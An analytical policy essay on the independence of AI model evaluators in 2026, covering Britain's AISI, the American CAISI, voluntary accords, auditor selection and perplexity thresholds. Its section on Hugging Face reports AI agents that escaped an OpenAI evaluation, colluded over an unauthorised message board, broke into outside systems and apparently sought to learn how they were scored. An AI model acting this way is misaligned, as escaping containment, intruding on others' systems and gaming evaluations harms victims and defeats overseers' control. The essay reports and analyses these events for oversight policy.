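The access returned in October, after 17 days according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, had lobbied for the change. When a reporter asked if it would last, he answered, "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

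Nothing in these accounts suggests that the American government was punishing AISI for an unwelcome finding, and a government can reasonably want to fix its own networks first. But the companies learned that they could leave AISI out of a major release, and AISI's access turned out to depend on the American government as well as on them. A law requiring access before a model goes on sale in Britain would help stop companies from leaving AISI out. It would do less to reduce AISI's dependence on the American government, which could order a company not to comply.

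### The American centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests AI systems for the US government. It succeeded the AI Safety Institute that the Biden administration founded. In 2026, CAISI had far less money than AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, including part of a loan. Transformer also credits it with some of the strongest technical staff in Washington.

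In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. A government could honestly decide that a tester shouldn't come straight from a company he has to test, but the centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had once led a team at OpenAI. Burns's replacement resigned within months.

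In May the department took down a web page about its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without giving a reason. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. In July AISI posted one joint assessment with the centre, which found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. AISI, as the British partner, may simply have been free to publish when the centre wasn't. But the study was of a foreign model, and its result suited American companies.

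The centre also struggled to influence decisions inside the government. Earlier in the year, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, and its head reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Yet Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence. The outcome came from a struggle among the president's chief of staff, the treasury secretary, Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, and several business leaders. An assessment that officials barely use in a decision, even an accurate one, meets only half the definition of an independent assessment.

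By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent director. According to two unnamed former officials cited in Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials would soften or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre influence and money.

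The second view has some merit, since the centre had little of either when it was further away. But an adviser who reports privately to a politician and can't publish has no way to correct him if he misrepresents the advice. British ministers quoted the Southwood group's estimate on mad cow disease but left out its warning, which people could discover because the full report was public. In late 2026, nobody outside the American government could check what politicians said about an assessment of an American model against the assessment itself.

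Much of this pressure came from politicians instead of companies. In August OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Stigler's theory doesn't obviously explain why an industry leader would want a better-funded inspector, unless it hopes that a friendly tester without legal powers will keep away a regulator that has them. A presidential order also imposed the limits on the committee that reviews reactors, though the nuclear industry had complained about that committee for years.

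In June, a House committee worked on a bill to protect the centre, which would write the centre's duties into law, raise its funding to $20 million and require a study of whether to move it. Some legislators see a conflict between testing for danger and the Commerce Department's main purpose of promoting economic growth. A similar conflict led Congress to abolish the AEC. One possible new home is the Department of Energy, but it has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so the move could replace one conflict with another.

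### The president's advisers

Trump has also commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The council's members include Sacks, a venture capitalist who stepped down as the president's AI adviser earlier in the year. The Associated Press notes that his expertise was in investing in technology, not testing models.

Sacks had pressed for policies that suited the industry before the president asked for the report, so his selection explains his likely contribution better than any social influence at the council's meetings. An investor may know things about the industry that an engineer does not, including what a rule would cost. But the president already had Sacks's advice, and will learn something new from the report only if other members disagree with Sacks and can say so in print.

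The administration has also moved AI oversight towards the security agencies. Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that this treats decisions about models as matters for secrecy and executive discretion, and overshadows privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. The work of the atomic scientists in 1945 was treated similarly, with more justification because the country was at war.

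### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, AI agents that had escaped from a security evaluation inside OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform researchers use to share models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. The public therefore first heard of the attack from the victim, which did not need OpenAI's permission to describe what had happened to its own computers.

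OpenAI published its account on 26 August, and Redwood Research and METR published outside reports the same day. METR, formerly called ARC Evals, is the nonprofit that had inspired Anthropic's safety policy. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack, according to Fortune's article on the three reports. METR found that the agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. METR thought the agents' main aim was to understand how the evaluation would score them, rather than to steal the answers.

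Agreement about the number of agents shows that the outsiders read the records much as OpenAI did. It is weaker evidence that the records were complete, because only OpenAI could show an investigator what the agents had written to one another. If the records are wrong, three reports based on them are little more reliable than one. Having three reports helps more with questions of interpretation, such as the agents' motive, because two people can read the same message and disagree.

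Hugging Face's own records provided a partial check because they could show what had reached its systems. Other victims have supplied similar evidence. In September Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered his government's Medicare statistics portal and opened files that were not public. A developer cannot easily keep such a failure secret, but victims can report a danger only after it has reached them.

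### Evaluators inside the companies

Also in September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them and watch models during development. He committed Anthropic to the idea, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Such an evaluator could examine how a company trains its models, which AISI can't, and could raise a problem before the company had spent most of the money, which the Fermi reactor's critics were too late to do.

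NASA's internal safety staff knew more than its outside panel but depended on the managers they were checking. An evaluator embedded in an AI company would have the same advantage and weakness, and the company would decide which meetings she attended.

Amodei recommended METR for the work. The Bloomberg column in Mint mentions questions about METR's independence and argues that companies shouldn't have the only say in who oversees them. It argues for AISI instead, which has no commercial conflict of interest. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, also thought AISI would be a good candidate, as one of a range of evaluators. METR influenced company policies early on, so it has a stake in those policies looking sound. That influence may also explain why companies trust it enough to give it access.

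The promise is voluntary, and the Associated Press points out that the companies can restrict evaluators' access or stop using the evaluators altogether. An embedded evaluator would be much more independent if a public body chose her and paid her from a levy on the companies. She would also need the right to publish her conclusions, after a delay long enough to remove trade secrets and dangerous details. Neither Amodei's promise nor Altman's created a public body to choose and pay evaluators.

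### Auditors and the White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord on what the president calls super intelligence. According to Forbes, its provisions include internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump had asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and by November his administration had not said how it would monitor the results.

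A company that hires its own auditor can choose one that is likely to approve its safeguards. Suppose the safeguards are seriously flawed, and each of five audit firms has an even chance of noticing. If the firms judge independently and the company can sound out all five before choosing, it has about a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one that is satisfied. If a government assigned one of the five at random, the chance of getting a satisfied auditor would be 50 per cent. The company need not bribe anyone, and the firm it picks may sincerely believe that the safeguards work.

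The draft Great American AI Act would partly prevent this. CAISI would license and oversee the organisations that audit frontier models, and developers would have to use one, though they could ignore its recommendations. The draft would also authorise $100 million for CAISI, but by the middle of the year a dispute over how far the bill should override state laws had left it almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

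Auditors would also need to agree on what to examine. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. An agent can make a serious mistake and still book the right flight. To find the mistake, the auditor has to read the full record of what the agent did, which the developer usually holds. A licence that certified an auditor's skill but gave no right to these records would leave the company in control of the evidence.

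Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help British audit firms by defining what a good evaluation requires, and to make its free testing software, Inspect, the common standard. This would lower the firms' costs and make their results easier to compare. But several national institutes already use Inspect, and evaluators who all use the same tools may all miss the same failure. Ten other countries have set up bodies like AISI, but if they test with the same tools, their agreement with AISI would be weak evidence that its judgements are right. A government could reduce this risk by paying a few groups to build their own tests without seeing AISI's.

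### OpenAI's yardstick

Companies have also proposed ways to decide when a model has become too capable. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence, and for proof of adequate safeguards before a developer passes each threshold. It suggests measuring progress towards the thresholds mainly by perplexity, alongside other tests.

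Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word or part of a word, gives a probability to every possible continuation. If it gave the actual continuations the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity.

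The proposal is attractive because an outsider could check perplexity almost as easily as Teller's safety distance for reactors, if a public body chose the text and ran the model on it. If each company chose its own text, the figures would be hard to compare, because some passages are easier to predict than others and a model may have been trained on the chosen text.

Perplexity measures ability, not behaviour, so it would not have revealed whether GPT-6 Astra was more or less likely than its predecessor to attack the wrong target. OpenAI partly addresses this by suggesting that a model should pass the first threshold only if people can still monitor it. It also writes that society must decide how far machines should surpass people. Even so, a government that adopted OpenAI's proposal would accept a developer's choice of what to measure before anyone had discussed where to set the limit.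 OpenAI has an interest in that choice, though it has also accepted some disadvantage by pausing training and evaluation of its best models in September and publishing its own perplexity figures.

### International panels

Governments have tried to get advice that depends less on any one company or country. One such attempt is the international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and which was first published in interim form in May 2024. It reviews existing research and sets out where experts disagree, which a single agreed conclusion would leave out. However, if companies don't release information about their models, the report can do little more than point out the gap. Because AISI coordinates the report, it is also not a fully independent check on AISI.

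The European Union's AI Act provides for a scientific panel, whose members the European Commission selects. They must be independent of AI developers and publish their interests. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the Union, it can send the Commission a formal alert. The Commission can then demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model itself, and fine companies that refuse to cooperate. Neither AISI nor its American counterpart has anything similar. But the Commission decides whether to use these powers, and a panel with few members who have built such models may not know which documents to ask for.
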